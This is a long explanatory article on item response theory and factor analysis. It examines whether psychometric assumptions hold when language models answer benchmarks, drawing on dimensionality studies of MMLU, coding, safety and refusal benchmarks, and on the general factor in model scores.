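# Do the assumptions of human psychometrics hold for AI systems?

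## What does item response theory assume about whoever takes a test?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that explain a person's answers to test questions by an ability that can't be observed directly. It belongs to psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological characteristics such as knowledge, intelligence and personality. Testing organisations use it to build or score the TOEFL, the GRE and the SAT, as Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) note in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. Factor analysis, an older related method, similarly explains correlations among test scores by unobserved factors. Over the past decade, researchers have applied both methods to AI, treating models as the test takers and benchmarks (standard collections of questions or tasks for comparing models) as the tests. Both methods make assumptions about the test taker that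 psychometricians developed with people in mind.

### From a table of answers to an ability

Item response theory models the data in a response matrix, a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. An item is one scored question or task, and a respondent is whoever or whatever answers it. Each cell holds 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here are the results for three pupils on a four-item school exam.

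| Pupil | Fractions, item 1 | Fractions, item 2 | French, item 1 | French, item 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

All three have the same percentage score, so the percentages help little in predicting how Ada or Ben will do on a third fractions question. Adding up a row treats the items as interchangeable measures of one thing, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they measure one thing. The sum also gives every item the same weight. Lalor and colleagues objected to this equal weighting in the evaluation of language software, because an item that every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, counts as much as an item that separates the systems, yet gives no information about which system is better.

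IRT replaces the sum with an explicit claim about how answers come about. Its workhorse is the two-parameter logistic model (2PL):

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the respondent answers the item correctly. θ is the respondent's ability, which is a latent trait, that is, an unobserved property inferred from answers. The other two numbers describe the item. Its difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability, and a respondent whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, a, determines how steeply P rises with θ around that point. For a respondent one unit above the item's difficulty, P is 0.62 if a is 0.5, 0.73 if a is 1, and 0.88 if a is 2. The graph of P against θ is an S-shaped curve called the item response function.

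A simpler version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives all items the same discrimination and lets only difficulty vary. Under that model, the number of right answers contains all the information in the data about θ, so ranking pupils who sit the same test by percentage gives the same order as ranking them by estimated ability. The plain percentage therefore has a measurement model behind it, though a rather strict one. In the 2PL, the analyst instead weights each right answer by the item's discrimination.

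Multiple-choice items need a further number, because even a respondent who knows nothing will sometimes hit the right option. The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four options, c is often set near 0.25, so the curve climbs from 0.25 to 1. A four-parameter version also lowers the top of the curve below 1 to allow for careless mistakes by strong respondents. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses that upper limit to look for wrong answer keys. If even the best models rarely match the official answer, that answer may be wrong.

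The abilities and the item parameters are both unknown at first, so the analyst has to estimate them from the same table. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, credit one classic procedure to Birnbaum. The analyst starts with rough abilities, such as the number of right answers, fits the item curves to them, re-estimates the abilities from the curves, and repeats the last two steps.

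The resulting scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each θ − b, and hence each probability, unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) set the average item difficulty to zero when they fitted a one-parameter model to roughly 80 language models in *The Masked Advantage*. Land and Bikel instead pull the abilities of their 114 models towards a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. On their scale, a θ of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of that group. In *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales*, Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024) point out that any stretching of the θ scale that preserves the order of respondents, with the curves redrawn to match, gives an equally valid model, so the distance between two abilities has no meaning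 of its own.

### One ability, and nothing left over

Lists of IRT's assumptions vary a little, but four recur. One is unidimensionality, the assumption that a single ability explains why answers to different items are correlated. A mathematics exam full of long word problems can violate it. A pupil who calculates well but reads slowly and a pupil who reads quickly but cannot calculate may both score 60 per cent. The score then no longer measures a single ability, and the ranking of the class depends on how much reading the exam requires.

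Even when the assumption holds, it does not identify the one ability. *Methodology Review*, Hattie's survey of statistics for checking unidimensionality, gives an example in which ten items test ten different skills, each pitched at one school grade from the first to the tenth. Ten children take the test, one average child from each grade. Each child will very probably solve every item the younger children solve, plus one more. One dimension describes these data well. Hattie suggests calling it "development", and none of the ten skills would be a better name.

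Item response theory assumes local independence, meaning that answers to different items are statistically independent among respondents of equal ability. An exam violates this assumption when part (b) of a question needs the result of part (a), because a mistake in (a) then loses marks on both. *Dimensionality and predictive validity of the HAM-Nat*, a study of a science test for medical school admission, lists similar answer formats, overlapping content, differences in schooling, and fatigue as other sources of dependence. A score based on dependent items counts some evidence twice, so it appears more reliable than it is. The estimates of item difficulty and discrimination also become inaccurate.

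For example, a respondent with θ = 0 has a 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 chance of correctly answering an easy item with a = 1 and b = −1, and a 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27 chance on a hard item with a = 1 and b = 1. Under local independence, the chance of getting both right is the product, 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20. If everybody at θ = 0 who solved the hard item also solved the easy one, the chance of getting both right would be 0.27, and something besides ability would have to link the two items. Psychometricians call the link that remains after accounting for ability a residual correlation.

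Items may still correlate, even strongly, across a group of mixed ability. If half the respondents are at θ = −2 and half at θ = 2, 61 per cent of the whole group will solve the easy item and 39 per cent the hard one. If answers to the two items were independent across the whole group, 24 per cent would solve both, but under the model 35 per cent do. All of the surplus comes from the gap in ability, because answers remain independent within each half.

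Formally, psychometricians call a test unidimensional if one number per respondent is enough to make the answers locally independent. Hattie cites an equivalent formulation from Lord and Novick (1968), in which, once you know a person's value on the trait, nothing more you could learn from them would help explain their performance. The two assumptions are close enough that Wallmark and colleagues treat local independence as a consequence of unidimensionality, but they are not identical. Unidimensionality requires local independence given exactly one ability, while Hattie points out that answers can also be locally independent given two abilities, or given none if the items are unrelated.

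Under the strict definition, printing the same question twice on an exam adds a dimension, because θ alone cannot explain why the two answers always agree. Yet no teacher would say that the exam now tests a second skill. In practice, psychometricians require only one dominant ability, strong enough that the remaining dependencies between answers do not noticeably distort the estimates of θ. How much distortion is acceptable is a matter of judgement, and much of the disagreement over whether a given test is unidimensional comes from differences in that judgement.

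### Curves that never fall

Monotonicity is the assumption that the probability of a correct answer never falls as ability rises. School exams sometimes violate it. For example, a physics exam might include the question of whether heavy objects fall faster than light ones, with "no" as the correct answer. A middling pupil who has learned the rule answers no and gets the mark, while a very good pupil thinks of air resistance, answers yes and loses it. Because a right answer to such an item may indicate less knowledge, giving credit for it penalises the pupils who should score highest.

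Wallmark and colleagues explain why an analyst should not let the curves rise and fall freely to fit the data. Suppose a mathematics item and a reading item measure quite different things. There are four possible patterns of right and wrong answers, and with unrestricted curves the analyst can fit them perfectly by giving each pattern its own stretch of the θ scale. But moving up that scale no longer means getting better at anything, because it combines two abilities. Some published IRT models do allow non-monotone curves and fit real data better as a result, which Wallmark and colleagues regard as a kind of cheating.

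Traditional IRT assumes local independence, monotonicity, and far fewer abilities than items. Junker (1990), in *Progress in Characterizing Strictly Unidimensional IRT Representations*, points out that dropping any one of these entirely lets the model fit every possible table of right and wrong answers. For monotonicity, Junker repeats a construction by Suppes and Zanotti that writes each respondent's answers as the binary digits of θ. A pupil who answers right, wrong, right gets θ = 0.101 in binary, or 0.625 in decimal, and the "curve" for each item just gives that item's digit. If the analyst allows as many abilities as items, each ability can record one answer. Without local independence, θ can be 1 for those who got everything right and 0 for everybody else, though it then explains almost nothing. A model that fits any data cannot be wrong, so statements about ability get their content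 from these assumptions.

### The same item for everyone

Examination boards want to compare pupils who sat different papers, which requires parameter invariance. An item's difficulty and discrimination should be the same whichever group of respondents the analyst uses to estimate them, apart from the choice of scale. A strong class will have a higher share of right answers than a weak one, but the item's difficulty parameter, b, should be the same for both. A probability question about a deck of cards may violate this assumption, because pupils who play cards at home find it easier than equally able pupils who first have to work out what a suit is. If the board calibrates the item on card players, it will underestimate everyone else's ability. Enough such items would make the comparison between the groups invalid, even if the ranking within each group is sound.

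The main appeal of IRT is invariance, which means that estimates of the trait do not depend on the particular items, and item parameters do not depend on the particular sample. *State of the psychometric methods*, a paper on questionnaires for patients, describes this as a benefit of IRT when the other assumptions hold and the model fits the data. In his dissertation, *Investigations of parameter invariance in IRT models*, Rupp observes that researchers often treat invariance as a guaranteed property of the model rather than something to investigate. A related property, measurement invariance, means that respondents with the same trait level should give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

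### Factor analysis

Factor analysis starts from correlations instead of single answers. Suppose several hundred people take six tests, and people who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. The analyst assumes that each score equals a hidden variable common to the tests, called a factor, multiplied by a number called the loading, plus a remainder particular to that test. The loading expresses how strongly the test is linked to the factor. With standardised scores and a single factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 imply a correlation of 0.48. The analyst looks for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and adds more factors if one is not enough.

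The square of a test's loading on a factor is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. If the loading is 0.8, that share is 64 per cent. *Matching IRT Models to Patient-Reported Outcomes Constructs* divides the remaining variance, here 36 per cent, into systematic variance specific to that test and random error. A general factor is a single factor on which every test in the set loads positively.

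Factor analysis is closely related to IRT. For items marked right or wrong, discrimination corresponds to the loading. Factor analysis also assumes a weaker form of local independence, in which the remainders must be uncorrelated but need not be fully independent. It has the same limitation as Hattie's example of the ten schoolchildren, because the correlations determine the loadings but the analyst has to name the factor.

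### Models as respondents

Researchers gave machines psychological tests long before anyone fitted item response curves to the answers. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to a program that Evans wrote in 1964 to solve parts of intelligence tests. Most AI benchmarks instead reported average accuracy and did not model what produced the answers.

Researchers began applying IRT to AI around 2016, in two forms that differ in who supplied the data. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues took all their responses from machines. Their respondents were 128 classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, from 15 families of methods. Their items were the individual examples in a dataset, such as the 270 records in a collection of heart-disease data. An earlier trial had used only one method, random forests, with varying numbers of decision trees,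 and ability rose smoothly with the number of trees. To see how the scale would behave with a more varied group, they added seven artificial respondents, including one that was always right, one that was always wrong and three that guessed at random.

Lalor and colleagues calibrated their items on people, using 180 pairs of sentences split into two sets of 90. About a thousand online workers per set judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers removed items that fitted the item response model badly or failed to separate strong respondents from weak ones, and used the rest to place a language system on the human scale. They found that high accuracy did not always translate into a high ability score. The design depends heavily on parameter invariance, because it assumes that a sentence pair is as hard for software as it is for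 people.

Today the respondents are usually language models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted a separate 2PL for each of six benchmarks to the answers of 102 language models, and used the item parameters to choose questions for further models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, this predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark better than random selection did, using a fiftieth as many questions. Land and Bikel analysed 114 models and 20,986 items. Of the 200 items their method flagged as most suspect, 95 per cent had a wrong answer key, judged against labels from a strong language model.

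Picking informative questions and catching faulty answer keys are real gains, but they depend less on IRT's assumptions than calling θ a model's ability does. The ratio of respondents to items has also reversed. Lalor and colleagues had roughly eleven people per item, whereas Land and Bikel have about 180 items per model. IRT also normally treats different respondents' answers as independent, but Land and Bikel had to select their panel so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more.

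Language models also differ from human examinees in more basic ways, several of which Ye and colleagues discuss. A model normally produces text by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. An evaluator can therefore give it the same item a thousand times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and get answers that may disagree, which raises the question of what P means for a single respondent. Rewording the question or the instructions can also change the answer, so two phrasings may not count as one item with one difficulty. The test may also have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination, in which case some right answers come from memory and others from skill. Finally, people's abilities grow together over years of childhood and schooling, which models don't go through. Psychometricians first found test scores rising and falling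 together in people who had grown up that way.

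## Does one ability explain the answers to a single benchmark?

A benchmark usually has one score, and researchers who fit a one-ability model to it, as Hofmann and colleagues did with six benchmarks, assume that one ability is enough to explain the answers. Analysts can test this assumption by looking at how items correlate across many AI systems and estimating the benchmark's dimensionality, the number of separate abilities needed to explain those correlations.

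### Counting dimensions

Suppose several hundred models have answered ten items. The analyst correlates every item with every other and splits the table of correlations into ten components. Each component is a weighted sum of the items, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first component is the sum that varies most across models, and each later one is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components. The variance of a component is its eigenvalue, and for ten standardised items the eigenvalues add up to 10. If every model that solved one item solved them all, the first eigenvalue would be 10 and the others 0. If the items were uncorrelated, each eigenvalue would be 1.

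In a finite sample, even unrelated items correlate slightly by chance, which pushes the largest eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates how large these chance eigenvalues are. In one common version, the analyst shuffles the answers to each item among the models, which keeps the item's difficulty the same but removes any real link between items. After repeating this a hundred times or more, the analyst keeps only the components whose eigenvalues in the original data exceed 95 per cent of the shuffled ones at the same rank.

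Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, use a quicker summary, which they call effective dimensionality (ED). It is the participation ratio, a formula from condensed-matter physics, where each λ is an eigenvalue:

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, with the rest zero, this gives 10² / (64 + 1 + 1) = 100 / 66, or about 1.5. The two smaller components together add only about half a dimension. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a single nonzero eigenvalue would give 1. The ratio therefore depends on how evenly the components share the variance, and it may differ from the number of abilities.

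### Why the counts run high

Right-or-wrong scoring makes a benchmark look more multidimensional than it is. If 90 per cent of models solve an easy item, 10 per cent solve a hard one, and every model that solves the hard item also solves the easy one, then one ability explains the answers perfectly. Yet the correlation between the two items is only 0.11. Items of similar difficulty can correlate much more strongly, so an analysis of the correlations may find one component for the easy items and another for the hard ones. A tetrachoric correlation corrects for this by treating each answer as a record of whether a continuous score passed a cut-off, then estimating how strongly the two underlying scores correlate. When Sha and Zhao made this correction, their dimensionality values fell by roughly half.

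Random error in single answers has a similar effect. If 100 items all depend on one ability and any two have a correlation of 0.3, the first eigenvalue is 30.7 and the other 99 are 0.7 each. Those 99 eigenvalues are only noise, but they raise the participation ratio to 10. For standardised items, the ratio is one divided by the average squared correlation (counting each item's correlation with itself), so anything that weakens the correlations raises the ratio.

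Sha and Zhao used artificial data to measure how far off estimates of the number of abilities can be. They simulated the answers of 100 models to 500 items, with between one and 20 true abilities in each dataset. Effective dimensionality ranked the datasets almost correctly, but it was 1.5 to 8 times the true number of abilities, and the errors were largest when there were few abilities. Parallel analysis gave estimates closer to the true number.

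Another problem is that AI datasets can have many items but few respondents. One dataset in *BenchScope* has 12,257 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, but only 47 models as respondents. That gives about 75 million correlations between pairs of items, and with so few respondents, the correlation between two unrelated items is typically about 0.15 away from zero. Psychometricians have formal tests of whether one ability explains the answers, such as DIMTEST and DETECT, which look for items that still correlate among respondents with similar scores. But those tests need many respondents at each score level, and Sha and Zhao describe them as suited to exams with a moderate number of items and a large population of examinees. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) make the broader point in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from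 the kind of data human testing produces.

### Twenty-two benchmarks

Sha and Zhao computed effective dimensionality for 22 benchmarks, five of which are shown below. The column for unrelated answers gives the value their formula predicts for a table of answers of the same size with no structure. That value is the number of items times the number of models, divided by the sum of the two.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Effective dimensionality | If answers were unrelated | Factors by parallel analysis |
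|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 1,140 | 153 | 28.9 | 134.9 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 500 | 134 | 7.9 | 105.7 | 4 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 12,257 | 47 | 6.8 | 46.8 | – |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,055 | 52 | 6.2 | 49.6 | 3 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 | 98.3 | 3 |

All five values are far below what unrelated answers would produce, so each of these benchmarks has a good deal of common structure. Seven of the other values in *BenchScope* are hard to compare with these because they are based on three to seven sub-scores per model instead of individual items. These are the values for MuSR, AgentBench, GPQA, MATH, GAIA, EvalPlus and the Open LLM Leaderboard's set of six benchmarks. Effective dimensionality can't exceed the number of scores, so the highest possible value for GAIA,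 which tests AI agents at three difficulty levels, is 3, and its actual value is 1.2.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) comes closest to measuring a single ability. It has 20 task categories, but the first component accounts for 81 per cent of the variance between models. Parallel analysis still finds three factors, because it counts every component larger than chance would produce, however small. When Sha and Zhao analysed category scores instead of items, the second component's share of the variance rose from 5 to 26 per cent, and the 20 categories fell into seven groups. A few unusual categories, such as recognising when no function applies, count for more when every category has equal weight.

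For MMLU-Pro, the choice between items and categories has the opposite effect. The value is 6.8 by item and 1.1 by subject, using average scores in 14 subjects. Models' rankings in mathematics and physics are almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Sha and Zhao conclude that the 14 subjects measure one ability, which they call general knowledge retrieval. Averaging hundreds of items removes noise that inflates the item-level figure, but it would also hide any pair of abilities that every subject requires in similar proportions, such as recalling facts and calculating. So 6.8 is probably too high and 1.1 too low. The item-level figure is also unstable. It rose to 20.8 with 118 models instead of 47 and a slightly different set of items.

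Sha and Zhao conclude that BigCodeBench has eight or nine dimensions above chance, of which two or three are reproducible. Its initial count of 29 made it look like a clear exception among the benchmarks, but only eight components were stronger than those in shuffled data, and parallel analysis gave nine. Sha and Zhao then split the models into random halves and checked whether the same components appeared in both. The first did, with an average correlation of 0.86 between halves, and the second did less clearly (0.69). From the third onwards, the components depended on which models were in the sample.

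Sha and Zhao still regard BigCodeBench as unusually rich because its tasks correlate weakly with one another, at 0.13 on average against 0.27 for SWE-bench. They think this is because the tasks demand different kinds of reasoning, but random error would explain some of their results equally well. Effective dimensionality was about 18 for a hundred tasks that all use one software library and about 19 for a hundred drawn from seven libraries. Library overlap, difficulty and solution length together explained only about a tenth of the variation in how strongly tasks correlate. They attribute the rest to the logical structure of the tasks, but random error would also produce unexplained variation, and with 153 models chance alone typically shifts a correlation by about 0.08. The first component is also more than four times as large as the second, which is closer to one dominant ability than the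 figure of 29 suggests.

### Two abilities that are almost one

An alternative to counting components is to fit one model with a single ability and another with two, then compare how well they predict answers held out from the fitting. The answers must be held out because a second ability gives the model more numbers to adjust, so the two-ability model will match the answers used for fitting at least as well even if the second ability doesn't correspond to anything real.

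Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, ran this comparison on 14,042 MMLU items and 1,000 open-weight models. They used the fields that MMLU's designers had assigned to its 57 subjects to divide the items into 3,153 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 10,889 in other subjects. The two-ability model gave each language model a separate ability for each group, and the estimated correlation between the two abilities was 0.965. Paquin and Jain hid 5 per cent of the answers before fitting, and the two-ability model predicted these answers better than the one-ability model did.

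Paquin and Jain also checked the correlation without an item response model. Error in test scores keeps their correlation below 1 even if they measure the same ability, but an analyst can correct for this if the reliability of each score is known. Using 200 random selections of equal length from the two groups, they obtained a corrected correlation of 0.977, and it was below 1 in every selection. They trust this check more for judging uncertainty because the method they used to fit the two-ability model tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

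Strict unidimensionality therefore fails on MMLU. The improvement in prediction was 8.2 standard errors from zero. That figure may overstate the certainty, because the 1,000 models include many near copies and only 869 are distinct, but a correlation of exactly 1 still looks very unlikely.

The one-ability model fails by only a small margin. The two abilities have a correlation of 0.965, so they share 93 per cent of their variance. Adding the second ability improved prediction by a total of 243.6 nats, a unit of log-probability, across 703,696 hidden answers. If the one-ability model had given the correct prediction a typical probability of 0.7000, the second ability would raise it to 0.7002. With so much data, a statistical test can detect a difference that hardly anyone using the benchmark would notice.

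In practice, psychometricians use a looser standard called essential unidimensionality, which requires one dominant ability and allows secondary dimensions small enough to ignore. William Stout, the statistician who developed DIMTEST, defined it mathematically. Among respondents of equal ability, the average size of the covariance between pairs of items must approach zero as the test gets longer, even if some pairs still covary. The exam with a question printed twice meets this definition because the repetition affects only one pair among thousands. But a benchmark has a fixed length, so how large the average covariance can acceptably be still depends on what the score is for.

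A single MMLU score is adequate for ranking a broad range of models. On standardised scales, 83.5 per cent of the models have STEM and non-STEM abilities within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. But models tuned for reasoning systematically do better in STEM than expected from their other results, and for one of them, Qwen2-72B, the gap is 0.88 standard deviations. The STEM score is therefore a better guide than the overall score when choosing between such a model and a more conventional one for scientific work.

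Paquin and Jain go further and argue that the overall score conflates retrieving facts with reasoning. Part of their case is that 22 per cent of the 50 best models overall drop out of the top 50 on STEM alone. But ranking models on random groups of 19 subjects, the number that MMLU counts as STEM, displaced just as many, so the drop is little evidence about STEM in particular. They also used features of the question text to predict difficulty, and found that some features matter only in STEM or only in the other subjects. For instance, questions dense with names and other specific entities are harder in STEM but not elsewhere. These differences in what makes questions hard don't show that models differ from one another in two ways, since questions that are hard for different reasons could still require the same ability. Paquin and Jain accept that the text analysis doesn't prove that a single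 ability score can't be compared across models.

The high correlation is also limited evidence because it comes from a single division of the items, which separates reasoning from recall only roughly. College biology is in the STEM group even though it requires a lot of memory, while formal logic is outside it. If both groups mix the same two abilities, their scores will correlate strongly, even though a different division might have separated those abilities better.

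### Why one dimension might be enough

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) gives a reason to expect a single dominant dimension in AI data even where human data have several. Language models share a basic training objective, predicting the next piece of internet text. Hardy and colleagues hypothesise that this objective dominates performance on diverse benchmarks, whatever later training adds.

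Hardy and colleagues present five subjects from MMLU as validation of the idea that one ability explains the answers to a benchmark, but they did not compare one-ability and two-ability models or estimate the number of dimensions. They tested how well various statistics find items that earlier reviewers had marked as flawed. Their own statistic rates an item by how well the other items predict it, assuming only that success on one item should go with success on another. In 86 per cent of comparisons on the MMLU data, it ranked a flawed item as more suspicious than a sound one. They warn that the method may flag too many sound items if a benchmark is strongly multidimensional, so its success is indirect evidence for a dominant ability. However, the method would probably work just as well if the benchmark measured two abilities correlated at 0.965.

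The hypothesis is weak in one respect: it relies on models sharing an objective, but dimensionality depends on how they differ. If models differed only in how well they had learned to predict text, one dimension might be enough, but developers also train them for different purposes. On BigCodeBench, the second component that Sha and Zhao found separates models specialised in code from general-purpose ones. On SWE-bench Verified, it separates pre-2025 software agents from later ones. If one agent is picked from each group, their scores on this component correctly identify the later one 97 per cent of the time. On MMLU, the second component separates reasoning-tuned models from the others. In all three cases the second dimension is much smaller than the first, so Hardy and colleagues may be right that one dimension dominates on these benchmarks. The second could still grow if developers' methods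 diverge further.

### When one score mixes different abilities

Safety benchmarks are a harder case, because being more capable doesn't always make a model safer. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses an item response model with several abilities per respondent. Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 AI models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without giving the item response model information about which benchmark each question came from. The researchers found two dominant dimensions, which they named general reasoning and safety, and found the same two when they repeated the analysis from scratch.

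Some single benchmarks contain both prompts that align with safety and prompts that align with reasoning. WildJailbreak has 2,000 prompts that try to trick a model into harmful behaviour and 250 harmless ones that check whether it refuses too much. The harmful prompts align mainly with safety and the harmless ones with reasoning. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Its copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, align more with reasoning, while the rest align with safety. The overall scores of both benchmarks still correlate at 0.90 with the safety dimension (ignoring the sign, which depends only on which end of the scale counts as high). The groups that align with reasoning are too small to change the overall scores much, so both benchmarks are close to being essentially unidimensional.

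One ability does not explain the answers to XSTest. About half its items reward refusing dangerous requests and half reward answering harmless ones, and its score correlates at 0.46 with reasoning and 0.53 with safety. A model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything would both score around 50 per cent, so nobody could tell from the score which one would help with a dangerous request.

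Ai2 also report that their method predicted 79 per cent of held-out answers correctly, against 70 per cent for a baseline that uses a model's overall benchmark score as its prediction for every question. That baseline ignores how hard each question is, so an item response model with a single ability might also have beaten it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the second dimension contributed.

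A study of more models gives better evidence on that point. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks, and used the 134 models with complete scores to study dimensionality. They fitted a separate one-ability statistical model to each benchmark, then applied factor analysis to the eight resulting ability estimates. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance, and three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 per cent. These factors come from comparing benchmarks, so they don't by themselves show that any one benchmark measures more than one ability.

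Because that procedure assumes one ability within each benchmark, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted statistical models with one to four abilities directly to 5,055 items, and tested them on language models left out of the fitting. Adding a second ability improved the log-probability of the unseen answers by 14,718 nats, a third by another 6,794 and a fourth by another 2,286. Per answer, the gain from the second ability is about sixty times what Paquin and Jain found on MMLU. The ratio is rough because the two studies hid answers in different ways, but it is hard to attribute a difference this large to method. A single safety score for the whole collection would fail even the lenient standard.

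Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are at least two dimensions. When they applied parallel analysis to the eight abilities, one version gave three factors and another gave two. Applying it to the individual items gave 22 factors, which they consider an overcount caused by having far fewer models than items.

The two safety studies also disagree about what excessive refusal is. Ai2 found that scores on harmless prompts group with scores on general reasoning. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, loads on the same factor as HarmBench but in the opposite direction, and that the two correlate at about −0.7. If the second finding is right, a benchmark that combined both kinds of item could have a single dimension and still produce a meaningless total, because half its items would reward strictness and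 the other half would penalise it. The choice of benchmarks may explain the disagreement. Ai2 included six reasoning benchmarks, so prompts that need careful reading could group with them, whereas the other study included none.

Even when one ability explains most of the answers to a benchmark, it may not be the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and developers commonly group it with safety benchmarks. To answer one item, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, a model has to keep track of who is who and rely on the evidence in the text. Ai2 found that BBQ scores correlate at 0.85 with general reasoning and at only −0.06 with safety, so a model with a low score may have misread the questions rather than relied on stereotypes.

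## Why do models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others?

BBQ was designed to measure social bias, but scores on it rise with general reasoning ability. Across large collections of language models, scores on tests of history, arithmetic, programming and common sense also mostly rise and fall together. People's scores on different mental tests are correlated too, and psychologists have argued about the reason for more than a century.

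In a varied set of mental tests, every test correlates positively with every other, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation in people at about 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in human test scores. Researchers have found the positive manifold in many cultures, and in dogs, orangutans and deer.

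### Three explanations for the human pattern

Charles Spearman, who described the pattern in 1904, proposed a common cause: a general ability, g, that each person has to some degree and that contributes to performance on every test. He thought each test also requires something specific to it, but people with more g would tend to do better on all of them. Later psychologists have suggested what g might be physically, and the candidates mentioned in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) include processing speed and a particular network of brain regions.

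Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without a common cause. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests share about 250 of the 500 processes each uses. If a score is the sum of the strengths of those processes, the correlation between two tests is 250 / 500, or 0.5, which is close to the average correlation between human cognitive tests. A factor analysis of ten such tests would produce a strong general factor, even though only about one of the 1,000 processes would contribute to all ten.

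In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary reads more easily, learns more from reading, and so picks up more words. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at the level it would reach alone plus 0.3 times the final level of the other. If the levels they would reach alone are equally variable and uncorrelated across children, the adult abilities will correlate at 0.55.

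All three accounts predict positive correlations and a dominant factor, so finding these in a set of scores doesn't show which account is right. Only mutualism depends on a developmental history. Models have something like one in their training, when learning one skill might make another easier to learn. Evidence for mutualism would have to come from copies of a model saved at successive points in its training, but benchmark studies mostly compare finished models.

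Spearman's and Thomson's accounts carry over more easily. A history question and a law question may both require a model to read a passage, recall facts and choose a lettered option, so two benchmarks can overlap in Thomson's sense. A common cause in Spearman's sense has to differ between models, so it could be their size or how much training they received. Krakauer suggests the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all language models, as a possible shared mechanism, but a design that nearly all models share can't by itself explain why some of them score higher than others.

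### General factors in model scores

Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, using data from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmark results. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance.

Part of the gap between models and people comes from the tests. Random error lowers correlations, and these model tests had a median reliability (the share of a score's variance that isn't random error) of 0.97. Ilić and Gignac think human intelligence subtests are closer to 0.75 or 0.80 in practice. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.62 would appear as 0.50. When they kept only the six shortest model tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The model tests also covered a narrower range than a full human test battery,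 since nine of the 12 were parts of MMLU and none was spatial. But human verbal subtests, which are also narrow in content, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the factor is probably stronger in models than in people, though by less than the headline percentages suggest.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar result from more recent data on 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on that factor above 0.76.

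High loadings don't guarantee that one factor explains all the correlations. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) fitted a one-factor model to 3,792 language models' scores on six benchmarks. The loadings ran from 0.65 to 0.997, but the one-factor model fitted poorly. Psychometricians check fit with RMSEA, which measures the mismatch between observed and predicted correlations, adjusted for the model's complexity. They usually want a value below 0.08, and this model's was 0.304.

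Both results can hold because the factor accounts for most of what these benchmarks have in common but misses links between particular pairs. The loadings imply a correlation of 0.68 between MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In Federiakin's revised estimates it is about 0.78, probably because MMLU also contains mathematics. HellaSwag tests common sense, and TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The loadings imply a correlation of 0.61 between these two, but it is about 0.46.

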